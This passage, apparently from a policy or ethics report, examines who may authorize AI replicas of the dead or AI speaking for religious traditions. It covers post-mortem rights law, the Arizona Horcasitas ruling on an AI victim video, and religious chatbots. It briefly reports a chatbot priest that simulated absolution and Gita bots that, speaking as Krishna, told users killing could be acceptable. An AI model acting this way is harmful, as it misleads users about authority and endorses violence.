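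The Netherlands has considered something similar. A possible Dutch proposal from July 2025 was summarised in a presentation at WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. It would expressly cover dead people, and the protection would last for 70 years after death.

Several scholars think these rights don't belong in copyright law. The Dutch copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz warns that treating control over deepfakes as intellectual property turns it into "a new licensing opportunity". Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026), in *Copyright or personality rights*, call the Danish approach fundamentally flawed in its concept and purpose. The objection is strongest after death, because the person can no longer refuse a bad deal and someone else can license their face as property. However, platforms already have procedures for removing infringing material, and a right that gets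 a fake video taken down within days may help a family more than one with a sounder theoretical basis. A legislature could keep the removal tool and still prevent heirs from selling what the dead person refused to sell.

### Letters, messages and accounts

None of these rights determines who may give a dead person's messages to a model. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), does not apply to data about the dead. Its preamble lets member states make their own rules, and protections vary by country. Denmark, for example, applies its data protection rules for ten years after a death.

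France went further in 2016, with a law that lets people leave directions on whether companies should keep, erase or pass on their data after they die, and name someone to carry them out. A company's terms of service cannot take this power away. If a person leaves no directions, the heirs have limited powers, mainly to settle the estate and have accounts closed. Someone who does not want to be made into a chatbot could direct a company to erase her messages, but her grandchildren would lose them too, as with Haneman's deletion right.

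Germany reached a different result through inheritance law. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice held that the parents of a 15-year-old girl who had died could access her Facebook account, because they had inherited her contract with the company as they would any other. They wanted to find out whether she had killed herself. The ruling let them read her messages but did not authorize them to publish her likeness or speak as her.

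Even broad data protection laws rarely cover what people do privately at home. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, so it generally doesn't apply to a mourner who loads saved messages into a program at home. A company that stores and processes those messages for customers is not exempt merely because its customers are. Where a country has extended data protection to the dead, an objection would realistically be directed at that company. The messages may also contain information about living people, who keep their own rights.

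### The answers side by side

The last column assumes that a relative builds a griefbot for private use and does not publish it.

| Country | Who decides after death | Term | Private griefbot covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Heirs for commercial use, bound by the dead person's wishes; relatives or a chosen person for dignity | 10 years for commercial use and images; no fixed end for dignity | Probably not |
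| China | Spouse, children and parents; otherwise other close relatives | While a close relative survives | Possibly, if it copies a face or voice |
| Spain | Person named in the will; otherwise any close relative; otherwise the prosecutor | 80 years for the prosecutor or a named organisation | Unclear |
| Brazil | Spouse or relatives, with a shorter list for images | No fixed term | Unclear |
| India | Nobody, under the Rajput ruling | Ends at death | No |
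| Canada outside Quebec | Nobody with a settled right | Privacy claims generally end at death | No |
| Quebec | Unsettled since 2002 | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| United Kingdom | Personal representatives, for false authorship only | 20 years | No |
| Australia | Whoever the company's contract favours | Set by the contract | Only by contract |
| Denmark (bill, October 2026; details from the 2025 draft) | The person, by consent in life; heirs for performers; otherwise unclear | 50 years | No |
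| Cyprus | The person, by consent in life; control after death unregulated | 50 years | No |
| France (data only) | The person, by directions; otherwise heirs, for limited purposes | No fixed term | No |

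## Can a relative authorize words the dead person never said?

Few of these laws address whether a relative can authorize words the dead person never said. The question arose in a 2025 Arizona criminal case, when a sister wrote a speech for her dead brother and played it, in his voice, to the judge about to sentence his killer.

### A sister's script

On 13 November 2021, Christopher Pelkey and Gabriel Horcasitas stopped at the same red light. Pelkey, a 37-year-old Army veteran, got out of his truck and walked towards Horcasitas's car, and Horcasitas shot him, according to an Associated Press story in the Copper Courier. Horcasitas said he acted in self-defence. A first jury found him guilty, but those verdicts did not stand because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. In 2025 a second jury convicted him of manslaughter.

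At American sentencing hearings, people hurt by a crime may usually tell the judge how it affected them. In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), the US Supreme Court left states free to allow these victim impact statements, and many states set few limits on their emotional content, as Mind Matters (2025) complains. Nearly 50 of Pelkey's family and friends wrote to Judge Todd Lang, and ten spoke at the hearing on 1 May 2025, as Martinson (2025) reported in *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*.

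Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, struggled to decide what to say, so she wrote a script for her brother to speak instead. Her husband made the video from Pelkey's picture and a copy of his voice. The night before the hearing, Wales told the family's lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, who hesitated because she had never heard of anyone doing this in an Arizona court. OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025) reports that Gattuso changed her mind after watching the video. She said Arizona lets victims give their statements in any digital format.

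Wales wrote everything the figure in the video said. The figure began by saying it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". The video also included real footage of him. The figure told the court that it was a true representation of who he had been, unlike the portrait of him at trial. It then told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives," and added that they could have been friends in another life.

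Lang said from the bench, "I loved that AI." According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the later opinion at length, he also called the video genuine and thought Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" matched the character others had described that day. The family had demanded the maximum sentence, but Lang said of the figure on the screen, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence."

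Lang still gave Horcasitas the maximum of ten and a half years, though the prosecution had asked for nine and the defence for seven. That was also the standard term for the crime, and he could not go higher because the state had not alleged any aggravating factors. Wales told KYMA that she wanted to humanize her brother (*Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case*, 2026). Her plea for forgiveness may, surprisingly, have contributed to a sentence longer than the prosecutor wanted, because a warm, forgiving victim can make a killing seem worse.

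### Why the appeals court threw out the sentence

Horcasitas's lawyer filed notice of an appeal within hours, but he had not objected when Wales played the video. When a complaint is first raised on appeal, Arizona courts will correct only a "fundamental" error, one serious enough to deny the defendant a fair proceeding. On 30 September 2026, in *State v. Horcasitas* (1 CA-CR 25-0191), three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals found such an error. They upheld the conviction, vacated the sentence and sent the case back for resentencing. No Arizona court had previously ruled on an AI depiction of a victim.

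The judges compared the video with photographs that the state's supreme court had considered in 2013. The photographs showed a murdered police officer's children at his grave, and the court came close to finding that they went too far. The appeals judges wrote that the video did go too far because it "does not reflect actual events". The children had stood at the grave, but Pelkey never addressed his killer, and the video presented thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister".

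The court reasoned mainly that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would have said and Pelkey's own voice and opinions. When a sister tells a judge that her brother would have forgiven the defendant, the judge knows the claim is hers and can ask how close they were, whether grief has changed her picture of him, and what she hopes to achieve. The video instead shows him a man who seems to speak for himself and know his own mind, so he no longer has a sister to assess.

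The figure's statement that it was a true representation made this worse. Horcasitas and the prosecution had disputed how Pelkey behaved at the red light, and Pelkey now appeared to be vouching for his own character. The judges wrote that "no disclaimer could cure that error."

That sentence matters most for other uses of AI, and it can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, the video contradicted its own disclaimer by announcing that it was made with AI and then insisting that it truly represented Pelkey, so a more careful script might have passed. On the broad reading, a notice that a voice is artificial addresses the wrong problem, because listeners learn how the sound was made but not whose thoughts they are hearing. In *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, the technology lawyer Brown (2026) takes roughly the broad reading of the holding,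 treating the fault as one of attribution that disclosure did not repair.

The broad reading seems better, chiefly because Lang knew he was watching AI, and praised it as such, but still spoke of "his" forgiveness a few moments later. If knowing this did not keep an experienced judge from attributing the words to the dead man, a label is unlikely to do much for a museum visitor. The draft Danish law's exemption for clearly labelled imitations rests on the assumption that a label prevents confusion, but Lang was not confused about the technology.

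The court could not tell exactly how much the video affected the sentence, but it had "no question" that the video played a role. It held that Lang's reliance on the video made the hearing fundamentally unfair.

### The family's and the state's replies

The state argued that the video was reliable because it reflected what Wales believed her brother would have said, the two had been close, and it agreed with something Pelkey himself had written, which his brother read out in court. The state and the victims also argued that the video clearly credited Wales as its maker and was no different from any other video at a sentencing, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026).

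The argument from Pelkey's own writing is the best of these, but it also counts against the video. On the same day that another relative presented the video in court, Pelkey's brother read words that Pelkey had chosen, and anyone who doubted them could have asked to see the paper. If the written statement already conveyed what Pelkey believed, the video was unnecessary as evidence of it. The video added a message to Horcasitas in particular, which Pelkey had not written.

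Wales has accepted the ruling, with reservations. She told 404 Media that nobody had offered the video as evidence of guilt, that no jury saw it, and that she made it only after the verdict. She also thinks a soundbite has misrepresented Lang, who spoke for about half an hour and, by her account, mentioned the video once. Bot Mutiny points out that the remarks quoted in the opinion refer to it several times. Wales does not deny wanting to move Lang. She told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that nobody walks out of a film complaining that it was too powerful, and that a family has two hours to convey 37 years of a life to a stranger.

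Victim statements are meant to convey emotion, and courts accept tears, home videos and slideshows for that purpose. If the only objection to Wales's video were that it was moving, the same objection would apply to much of what families bring to court. The ruling therefore has to rest on the video's invented content rather than its emotional effect, and it mostly does. The judges had no complaint about the real footage of Pelkey in the same video, which may have been just as moving.

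Wales also compared AI with photography, which took about 15 years and some five landmark cases to become accepted as evidence. The comparison works for the real footage. Courts accepted photographs because a camera records what happened in front of it, and a better camera records it more faithfully. But better software would make Pelkey's face and laugh more convincing without making it any more likely that he would have said those words.

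At the new hearing, she plans to give her own statement again and, if necessary, read out the script she wrote for her brother. "Chris's sentiment does not change. The delivery method will," she said. Lang, who imposed the first sentence, is due to impose the new one, but nobody has set a date. He is unlikely to forget the video, so the new hearing may be of little practical benefit to Horcasitas.

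### What the judges left open

The ruling is about fairness to a defendant at sentencing. It does not forbid a family to make such a video, show it at a funeral or post it online, and it does not bind courts outside Arizona. The judges did not decide who controls Pelkey's face and voice, which would depend on heirs' property rights where a state recognises them.

Nobody had to decide whether the video wronged Pelkey. The successful objection came from the man who shot and killed him, who was entitled to object because the invented words might have lengthened his own sentence. The docket in the Arizona Court of Appeals' *State v. Horcasitas* (2026) lists Pelkey's relatives as a separate side with their own lawyer, and they used their own brief to defend the video. If the hearing had been a civil ceremony with no defendant, nobody present would have had a reason to complain, whatever Pelkey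 might have thought.

If the family had used the cloned voice only to read Pelkey's written statement aloud, the court's reasoning about imagined thoughts would not apply, because the words would be his. A defence lawyer could still argue that tone and facial expression carry meaning that the written statement lacks. If Pelkey had instead signed a document letting his sister speak as him after his death, that would answer the complaint that nobody asked him. It would not help Horcasitas, though, because the forgiveness would still come from her.

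Wales has chosen to read the script in person. She believes this is lawful, and the court's reasoning seems to support her, because when she says "this is what I think Chris would tell you", the judge would hear the same words but know that they are hers.

### How well does anyone know what another person would say?

The state's defence depended on Wales being right about her brother, and there are reasons to think she judged him well. She wrote forgiveness into his speech while the family was demanding the maximum sentence, so she had not simply given him her own opinion, and other speakers described a similar man.

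Hospitals routinely ask relatives for this kind of judgment. When a patient cannot speak, doctors turn to the family, and the usual standard is substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen, not what the relative would prefer. Researchers test how well this works by describing an illness and a treatment to patients who can still answer, asking whether they would want the treatment, and separately asking a relative to predict their answer. Spouses and children get many of these predictions wrong.

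Such a score measures something quite limited, because the relative only picks from a short list, often just yes or no, and random guessing would get half the yes-or-no answers right. The task is also easier than Wales's in one way, since the husband doesn't have to write out his wife's reasons in her own words.

Hospitals accept these errors because someone has to decide whether the patient goes on a ventilator, and a guess by someone who loves her is better than a guess by a stranger. But no one has to produce a speech for a dead man. Lang could have sentenced Horcasitas without one, as judges did in every earlier case.

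A model might do better than a sister, and there is now some evidence on how well language models imitate particular living people. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to each of 1,052 Americans for two hours. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer questions as that person from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants answered the same questions themselves twice, two weeks apart.

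The models reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own. People are inconsistent, so the researchers divided each model's score by the person's own consistency. If someone repeats 80 of 100 answers after two weeks and the model matches 68 of the 100, the model scores 68/80, or 85%. This is a fair way to judge a model, because nobody should expect it to predict a person's answers better than the person can repeat them. But the resulting score is higher than the raw rate of agreement, which is 68% in this example.

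A larger set of tests produced weaker results. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran 19 studies comparing a panel of Americans with their "digital twins", models given a great deal of information that the same people had provided earlier. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answer and the twin's averaged about 0.2. A correlation of that size means that one set of answers accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did. Adding detailed personal data helped the twins distinguish between people, but it did little to improve their predictions of a given person's exact answer.

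The two results are less contradictory than they look, because agreement and correlation measure different things. Suppose 70 people in 100 agree with some statement. A model that answers "agree" for everyone will match 70 of them without using any information about them as individuals. It gets no credit under correlation, which measures how well the model distinguishes the people who agree from those who disagree. Park and colleagues did show that their interviews helped, since models given only a few demographic facts did worse. Even so, a model can reach a high rate of agreement largely by giving the answers most people would give.

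When a model speaks as a dead person, the ways that person differed from others matter most, and correlation picks these up. Mara's family would want the woman who disliked the song everyone else loved, not an average grandmother of her age and region. A model whose answers vary too little will lose those differences first, even though its answers still sound reasonable.

A model can sound like someone without saying things that person would have agreed with. Schwitzgebel and colleagues tested their Dennett model by mixing his real answer to each question with four from the model and asking readers to find his. Experts on Dennett's work picked the right answer about half the time. Guessing would have given them one in five, so they could tell the difference, but not reliably. The test did not measure whether Dennett would have agreed with the model's answers, so an expert fooled by a sentence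 he would have rejected still counted as a success for the model.

All of these tests needed a living person to check the answers against, but Wales had her brother respond to his own death.

Better prediction would not solve this either, because some sentences do more than express an opinion. Forgiving is something a person does, like promising or apologising. Even if Wales knew for certain that her brother would have forgiven Horcasitas, he never did. Similarly, a wife who can predict her husband's vote in every election may not cast it for him.

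### The interview with Joaquin Oliver

Joaquin Oliver was 17 when a gunman killed him at his school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018. His parents, Manuel and Patricia, have campaigned for stricter gun laws ever since. In August 2025, on what would have been Joaquin's 25th birthday, the former CNN anchor Jim Acosta published an interview with an AI version of him that his parents had commissioned. Its face was animated from a photograph of him. When Acosta asked what had happened to Joaquin, it answered that gun violence had taken him too soon, then called for stronger gun laws and more support for mental health.

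Many viewers were appalled. Some called it exploitative or ghoulish, and others asked why a journalist would question software about school shootings when survivors of the shooting that killed Joaquin were alive and willing to talk. His father replied that people who objected to the AI were missing the real problem, which was that someone had shot his son. He knew that the program was not Joaquin and could not bring him back, but he was glad to hear the voice again. Acosta said the family had approached him.

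The parents' position is stronger than Wales's in some respects. No defendant's freedom depended on the interview, viewers could ignore it, and nobody in the family is known to have objected. Joaquin was also a minor when he died, so his parents had been entitled to make many decisions for him, and it may seem odd for them to lose that authority because somebody killed him.

But parents hold that authority to look after a child. It allows them to choose his school and consent to his operation, but not to announce political opinions in his name. Joaquin's parents may have a very good guess about what he would have thought of gun legislation at 25, but nobody knows, and even he could not have known at 17.

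The interview went further than the Arizona video in another way. Wales chose each sentence in the video and can be asked about any of them. The avatar answered questions, so on some points the parents had authorized a manner of speaking and a general direction, and a program generated the sentences.

The critics' best point is about argument more than taste. Manuel Oliver has argued for gun control in his own name for years, and opponents can disagree with him, however uncomfortably. Disagreeing with his murdered son is much harder, so an avatar of the boy that argues for a law is partly shielded from reply. The Arizona judges had a similar worry about a victim who spoke with an authority that nobody in the room could examine. The defence that everyone knew it was AI is no more convincing here than it was in Lang's courtroom.

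The critics went too far in treating the whole thing as a deception. The parents hid nothing, and their son's friends might well have shared their purpose. Critics could fairly object to the word "I" in the political answers, but that objection would not extend to a memorial in which a familiar voice talks about basketball.

### Testifying about the dead

If Mara's daughter tells a court that her mother would have forgiven somebody, she is a witness. She may be mistaken, and her brother can testify that Mara never forgave anyone. The judge can listen to both and conclude that Mara was more complicated than either child remembers. Relatives, friends and colleagues can all have the right to give such testimony without limiting one another's. None of them needs permission from Mara or from each other, and the Arizona ruling does not affect that right.

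A model that speaks as Mara leaves no room for her relatives to disagree openly, because whoever writes its lines speaks entirely in her voice. If her daughter makes an avatar that forgives and her son makes another that refuses to, listeners hear Mara contradict herself instead of learning that her children disagree about her. The son also has to argue with Mara rather than with his sister, because his sister has said nothing in her own name.

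Being the best witness to someone does not give a relative the authority to speak for them. Closeness is a reason to believe a daughter when she describes her mother, Mara, but only Mara could have authorized her daughter to attribute new sentences to her. Even with that permission, the daughter's guesses would not be Mara's thoughts. Mara could only have accepted the risk of being misrepresented, as Michael Bommer did when he let a company build a system that would go beyond his stories.

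Whether a relative's approval is enough depends on whether anybody else will act on the words. Joshua Barbeau, who used Project December to simulate his dead fiancée, knew where the replies came from and was the only person they could mislead. A relative's approval is probably enough for a conversation like that, or at least nobody else is well placed to refuse it. It is not enough when the words go to a judge, a voter, a biographer or a cousin deciding whether to contest a will. The relative should address these people under her own name, and if she wants to use the dead person's voice, she can have it read what that person actually wrote.

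A family can still convey most of what it wants to after that change. Wales can tell the court that her brother believed in a God who forgives, play the footage of him laughing, ask her other brother to read the written statement again, and explain what she thinks he would say to the man who shot him. The judge must then decide how far to believe her.

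## Who may speak for a religious tradition or a line of teachers?

In 2025 someone asked Pope Leo XIV to authorize an AI version of himself that would have let anyone sign on to a website for a "personal audience" and ask it questions. "I'm not going to authorize that," Leo told his biographer Elise Allen, according to Catholic News Service's *Pope nixes 'virtual pope' idea, explains concerns about AI* (2025). He added that the pope is high on the list of people an avatar should not represent.

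Pope Leo could refuse as a private person, because the project would copy his face and voice, and as pope, because its answers would seem to come from the head of a church with about 1.4 billion members. Few religious traditions have anyone in his position. Zen and Sunni Islam have no head, so a company that wants to build a chatbot for either may find dozens of people willing to approve it but nobody with the authority to do so. Whether the company needs approval at all depends on what the model does. If it does need approval, who can give it depends on how the tradition decides who speaks for it.

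### Describing, applying and speaking with authority

Suppose a Catholic father asked his son to scatter his ashes at sea. A chatbot describes the tradition if it tells the son that the Church lifted its ban on cremation in 1963 and in 2016 told Catholics not to scatter ashes. It applies the tradition to his case if it advises him to bury the ashes in a cemetery and say a prayer by the water instead. If it answers as a priest and permits him to scatter them, it speaks with the tradition's authority, or pretends to.

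It is plausible that nobody needs permission to describe a tradition. If permission were required, historians, journalists and former members could write about a religion only on terms its leaders accepted. Readers can still demand accuracy and sources they can check.

Applying a tradition takes judgment about which rules and facts matter, and well-informed people may disagree. Believers still often advise one another without a licence, and the person advised knows who gave the advice. A model can also give advice without permission if it makes clear whose reading it follows. It needs permission to use a title such as rabbi or lama, or to present its advice as the Church's own answer.

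Some religious statements take effect only because of who makes them, as when a priest absolves someone, a teacher ordains a student, or a jurist issues a ruling that followers will treat as binding. Like the forgiveness that Stacey Wales scripted for her brother, these are acts, and a model doesn't perform them by fluently imitating the words. Only someone who can confer the relevant office could permit a model to speak this way, and in some traditions nobody can confer it on a machine.

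### Where an office decides

The Catholic Church comes closest to having an official spokesman. Its teaching authority, the magisterium, belongs to the pope and the bishops, and canon law forbids any undertaking to claim the name "Catholic" without the consent of the competent church authority. A bishop or a Vatican department could therefore approve a chatbot or publicly disown one.

The best-known dispute concerns "Father Justin", an AI avatar launched in April 2024 by Catholic Answers, a lay-run group in California that explains and defends the faith. The avatar was a bearded man in a black cassock who answered questions aloud. According to Church Times, a journalist from The Pillar, a Catholic news site, tried it and reported that it had simulated a confession, including absolution and a penance. In Catholic teaching only a priest can absolve, so the absolution had no effect, but a user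 who believed it would have thought they had confessed.

Within days, Catholic Answers took away its AI priest's title and renamed him "Justin". Its president explained that the group had chosen a priest "to convey a quality of knowledge and authority", as Catholic News Agency's *Catholic Answers pulls plug on AI priest ‘Father Justin’* (2024) reported. That implied authority was the problem. The character's answer on why Catholics go to Mass, a few lines of scripture with a short explanation, would have been just as useful from a lay character or from the "plain search engine" that one priest said the group should have built. About 1,000 people an hour were using the app that week, so public interest did not mean that the clergy approved.

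Magisterium AI, which Longbeard launched in 2023, raises a less obvious problem because it has no face or clerical title but is named after the Church's teaching authority. Its founder, Matthew Harvey Sanders, insists that "The AI is not the Magisterium" and compares it to a law library, which is not a judge, according to Catholic Stand's *"Magisterium" is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT*. The Vatican has not formally approved it. Religion News Service reported that a priest who teaches philosophy at a pontifical university in Rome chaired its advisory board at the launch. Users could easily mistake his involvement for the Church's.

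The comparison to a library is too generous to Magisterium AI. A library gives readers books that contradict each other and lets them notice the contradictions, whereas Magisterium AI writes one answer. USCCB's *Catholic chat bot* reports that Magisterium AI draws on more than 5,700 documents of the magisterium and over 2,300 works of theology and philosophy. Those theologians had no authority to teach on the Church's behalf, but an answer that draws on both collections can hide which one a sentence came from.

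Benedict AI, which the new Benedict XVI Society announced in May 2026, is the more careful design. It draws mainly on the late pope's writings. Patrick Gruhn, the entrepreneur behind it, told Cusack (2026) that he wants something like "a perfect librarian who knows everything in the books". The article, *How AI is helping readers rediscover Benedict XVI*, appeared in a magazine on whose board Gruhn sits. When Window Light's *February Grab Bag* asked what Benedict would think of the current war in Iran, the tool replied that its sources had nothing on it and offered a 2009 address to Iranian bishops. It calls itself the Society's theological assistant and does not claim to be Benedict.

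The Benedict research tool has theologians overseeing the choice of texts and the support of Benedict's longtime secretary. That is plenty for a research tool, but it would not be enough for an AI that speaks as Benedict. It is hard to say what would be, because the secretary knew the man, the publishers hold many of the copyrights, and the reigning pope governs the office. Window Light notes, half joking, that a few Catholics never accepted Benedict's resignation and could treat his restored voice as that of the true pope. A living pope does have a reason to object to a replica of a dead one, even if the dead man would have enjoyed it, because an office passes to a successor only if its former holders stop giving answers.

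### An office that can only refuse

Sikh institutions are also strong, but they probably could not approve a model that speaks as a Guru. Before he died in 1708, Guru Gobind Singh, the tenth Guru, ended the line of human Gurus and gave the title to the scripture, the Guru Granth Sahib, which Sikhs treat as their living Guru.

In May 2025 the Indian YouTuber Dhruv Rathee took down a video on Sikh history after Sikhs protested its AI-generated images of the Gurus. The Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee, the elected body that manages the historic Sikh temples of Punjab, was among the objectors. The protesters objected to showing the Gurus as moving human figures at all, even if the video praised them.

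An artificial voice for Guru Nanak, the founder, would presumably be worse than a picture of him, because new sentences in the first person would compete with the scripture that now holds his office. The committee can refuse permission for such a voice, but nobody can grant it, because the tenth Guru ended the line of human Gurus. An outsider should take this as settled and ask instead, for example, whether a search tool for the scripture would be welcome, and what respect for the text would require of it.

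Even here the institutions don't speak for everyone. The Namdharis, a Sikh community, believe that the line of human Gurus continued after 1708. The committee's refusal carries little weight for a model of a Guru whom only Namdharis recognise.

### Lines of teachers

In a lineage, each teacher receives authority from a predecessor and may pass it on. In the Soto school of Zen Buddhism, this happens through dharma transmission, in which a teacher recognizes a student as able to teach and to authorize successors. A teacher can therefore approve an AI model within their own line, but teachers in other lines can ignore that approval, and nobody can disown the model on behalf of all Zen.

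In August 2024 Jundo Cohen, an American Zen teacher, ordained Emi Jido, an AI system from the Hong Kong company beingAI, as a novice priest. According to Tricycle, Cohen founded Treeleaf Zendo, an online Zen community, and is a dharma heir of the Japanese teacher Gudō Wafu Nishijima, who died in 2014.

Ordination as a Zen novice begins a person's training and does not authorize them to speak for the tradition. Treeleaf's *2025 Home-Leaving Ordination of Kojitsu, Shinkon & Koriki* (2025) names nine human trainees, adds Emi Jido in brackets, and lists the six "transmitted priests" separately. On the lineage's own terms, then, Cohen has admitted the system as a student. If he ever gave it transmission, it could in theory approve teachers itself, so that step would need far more justification than the ordination did.

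Ordination is also built around individuals, so it suits software badly. In *The Ordination of Emi Jido A.I* (Jundo, 2024), Cohen called the name Emi Jido, which means "Wise Heart, Compassionate Way", an aspiration for the system and "her further iterations". A human novice who changes is still the person the teacher ordained, but if beingAI replaces the underlying model, it isn't clear that anything Cohen examined remains.

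beingAI's *The first ordination of an AI* mentions discussions among Buddhist scholars and teachers to make sure that "the Buddhist community" endorsed the event. No body exists that could give such an endorsement, so the discussions could at most produce the support of the people who took part. Tricycle's *Buddhists have ordained trees. They have ordained mountains* recalls that ordinations have also included ghosts. These ordinations offer little precedent for an AI that people ask for advice. Monks in Thailand, for example, wrap a tree in robes to protect the forest from loggers.

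When a teacher dies, the heirs may disagree. Nishijima left several heirs, including the author Brad Warner, and none of them outranks the others. A developer building a model of Nishijima could get one heir's blessing and truthfully advertise it, even if another heir thought the model was absurd. The honest course is to name the heir who approved and to use only quotations where the heirs disagree.

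The line of leaders of the Chabad movement of Hasidic Judaism ended in 1994, when the seventh, Menachem Mendel Schneerson, died without a successor. Some of his followers still seek his guidance by slipping a written question into a volume of his published letters and reading the page where it lands. A chatbot trained on the letters would give them an answer that fits the question much better, which would make it harder to remember that he never considered the question. In the old practice, the follower at least reads a real letter and has to work out how it applies to them. Chabad's organisations keep his papers and publish his works, and could reasonably refuse to let anyone train a model on unpublished ones, but nobody inherited the power to say what he would answer now.

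### Asking before release

The Buddha also left no heir whom all Buddhists accept. At Kyoto University, Seiji Kumagai, a professor of Buddhist studies, and the startup Teraverse have been building Buddhist chatbots since 2021. The first BuddhaBot replied only with the wording of the scriptures. Its sources were reliable, but it could not answer in language users easily understood, as Kyoto University's *仏教対話AI の進化* (2023) explained when the team announced BuddhaBot-Plus. BuddhaBot-Plus quotes scripture first and then has one of OpenAI's models write an interpretation that applies it to the question.

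People wanted both versions released publicly, but the developers waited until a Buddhist body formally asked for the system. Bhutan's Central Monastic Body did so, according to Kyoto University's *BuddhaBot, Buddhist dialogue AI, marks its first overseas release* (2025), and its monks are to monitor the chatbot independently before other Buddhists get access. The Japan Times (2025) reported plans for a trial with 100 to 200 monks, and for access for all the country's monks by March 2027 at the earliest. Bhutan would decide later whether to give ordinary citizens access.

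BuddhaBot's developers have been more patient than most developers of religious chatbots, and they did things in the right order. But the approval has authority only where the body that gave it does. Bhutan follows a Tibetan form of Buddhism, so a monk in Sri Lanka or Japan has no reason to consider himself bound by the approval. The monitoring also depends on monks who are willing to doubt the answers. A senior official of Bhutan's monastic administration told Kyodo that "BuddhaBot is truthful and never lies". That may be fair to say of the quotations, but not of the interpretations.

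Kyoto University's *仏教対話 AI の多様化に成功* (2023) introduced chatbots from the same laboratory modelled on two named teachers: Vasubandhu, a fourth-century Indian philosopher, and Shinran, who founded the Jōdo Shinshū school in medieval Japan. No institution could plausibly answer for Vasubandhu, but at least two could answer for Shinran, since his school's largest branches each have a head temple in Kyoto and a leader descended from him. Either branch could approve or disown a Shinran chatbot for its own members. Both would have to deal with his famous remark, recorded by his followers, that he did not have a single disciple, because a chatbot that makes him everyone's personal adviser gives him a position he declined.

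### Scholars who disagree

Sunni Islam and most of Judaism rely on scholars whose authority depends on their learning and on the people who choose to follow them. A mufti's fatwa is an opinion, and a Muslim who finds it unpersuasive can usually ask another mufti. A scholar can therefore approve a chatbot that gives their own opinions, and disown one that misstates them, but no scholar can approve a chatbot that speaks for Islam.

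Shia Islam has a rule that bears on simulated scholars. Most Shia Muslims follow a senior jurist's rulings on practical matters. In his published manual, Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani of Najaf, Iraq, rules that a believer may not begin to follow a dead jurist, even one more learned than any living jurist. People who were already following the jurist when he died may in some circumstances keep to his rulings, but they must take any question he never answered to a living jurist.

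The rule is much older than chatbots but fits them well. A model of a dead ayatollah could report his rulings to people who still follow them, and historians could use it freely. However accurate its predictions were, it could not win him new followers or extend his rulings to new cases, because the believer needs a responsible person who is still thinking about the question and can change his mind.

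A religious movement's official body can endorse conflicting opinions. In Conservative Judaism, a movement centred in North America, the Committee on Jewish Law and Standards accepts an opinion as a valid position if six members vote for it. In December 2006 the committee accepted one opinion that upheld the traditional prohibition on gay relationships and another that lifted most of it. Each congregation's rabbi decides which to follow. A chatbot that presented either opinion as "the Conservative position" would misdescribe the movement, even if it quoted the opinion word for word.

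An outsider who builds a model for such a tradition should name the school and scholar behind each answer, and show the main disagreement where there is one. Mubeen AI, the Arabic heritage model whose historical figures answer as "us", does the first part reasonably well when it confines a figure to his own writings. The use of "us" is harder to defend, because the figure's colleagues may have disagreed with him.

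### Where there is no spokesperson

*Development of Christian AI* (2026), from the Kyoto University group, announced a "Protestant Catechism-Bot" intended partly for Japanese people unfamiliar with Christianity. Protestants have no common head or catechism. Martin Luther's catechism teaches that Christ's body and blood are truly present in the bread and wine of communion, while the Heidelberg Catechism, which Reformed churches use, denies that the bread becomes his body. Each church can vouch for its own catechism, but nobody can vouch for a "Protestant" answer to a question on which Protestants split in the sixteenth century.

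Hinduism has many teachers and temple authorities, but none has authority over the whole religion. In 2023 the news site Rest of World tested chatbots built on the Bhagavad Gita, a scripture in which the god Krishna counsels the warrior Arjuna before a battle. Several answered as Krishna, and some told users that killing was acceptable if it was one's duty. The makers could have defended this answer by citing the text, since Krishna does urge Arjuna to fight. But while a scholar explaining that passage describes the scripture, a chatbot that repeats the advice to an angry stranger applies it to someone it knows nothing about and presents it as a god's.

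No institution could have licensed a chatbot to speak as Krishna, or withdrawn the licence. Having no one to ask is not the same as having permission, though developers tend to treat it that way. They are free to publish, explain and argue about the Gita, as people always have, but they have no basis for answering as Krishna. If a developer wants the chatbot to give advice, a living teacher can put their own name to the advice and respond to complaints.

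### The cost of staying silent

An outsider who can't get permission might decide to say nothing. The philosopher Linda Alcoff examined that choice in "The Problem of Speaking for Others" (1991). One of her examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who had written first-person accounts of the lives of Native women. Native Canadian writers asked her to "move over" because her books were making it harder for theirs to reach readers, and she agreed.

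Alcoff's argument against speaking for others has two main steps. First, a speaker's social position affects what their words mean and how listeners receive them, so nobody can pass on another person's message unchanged. Second, privileged people who speak for those with less power have often strengthened the inequality they hoped to reduce. She also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate speaking for others from speaking about them, since someone who describes a group's needs helps decide how the world sees it.

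Alcoff rejects the view that people should speak only for themselves. She argues that this policy can be a way to avoid criticism and responsibility, that it assumes one person's words affect nobody else, and that it abandons people who need an advocate. Rigoberta Menchú, a K'iche' Maya activist, told the world about the massacres of Indigenous communities in Guatemala, and Alcoff thinks it would not have been better for her to describe only her own life. Alcoff recommends speaking with and to people where possible. Where it isn't, she says speakers should examine why they want to speak, consider how their position affects what they say, remain accountable for it, and look at what effects their words have.

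Sanders argues in *In Defense of Catholic AI* (Sanders, 2025) that young Catholics already ask chatbots about God and morality, so the real alternative to his tool, Magisterium AI, is a secular chatbot that may be hostile to their faith. He adds that priests and catechists make mistakes too, and that the tool is meant to send people from the screen to a parish.

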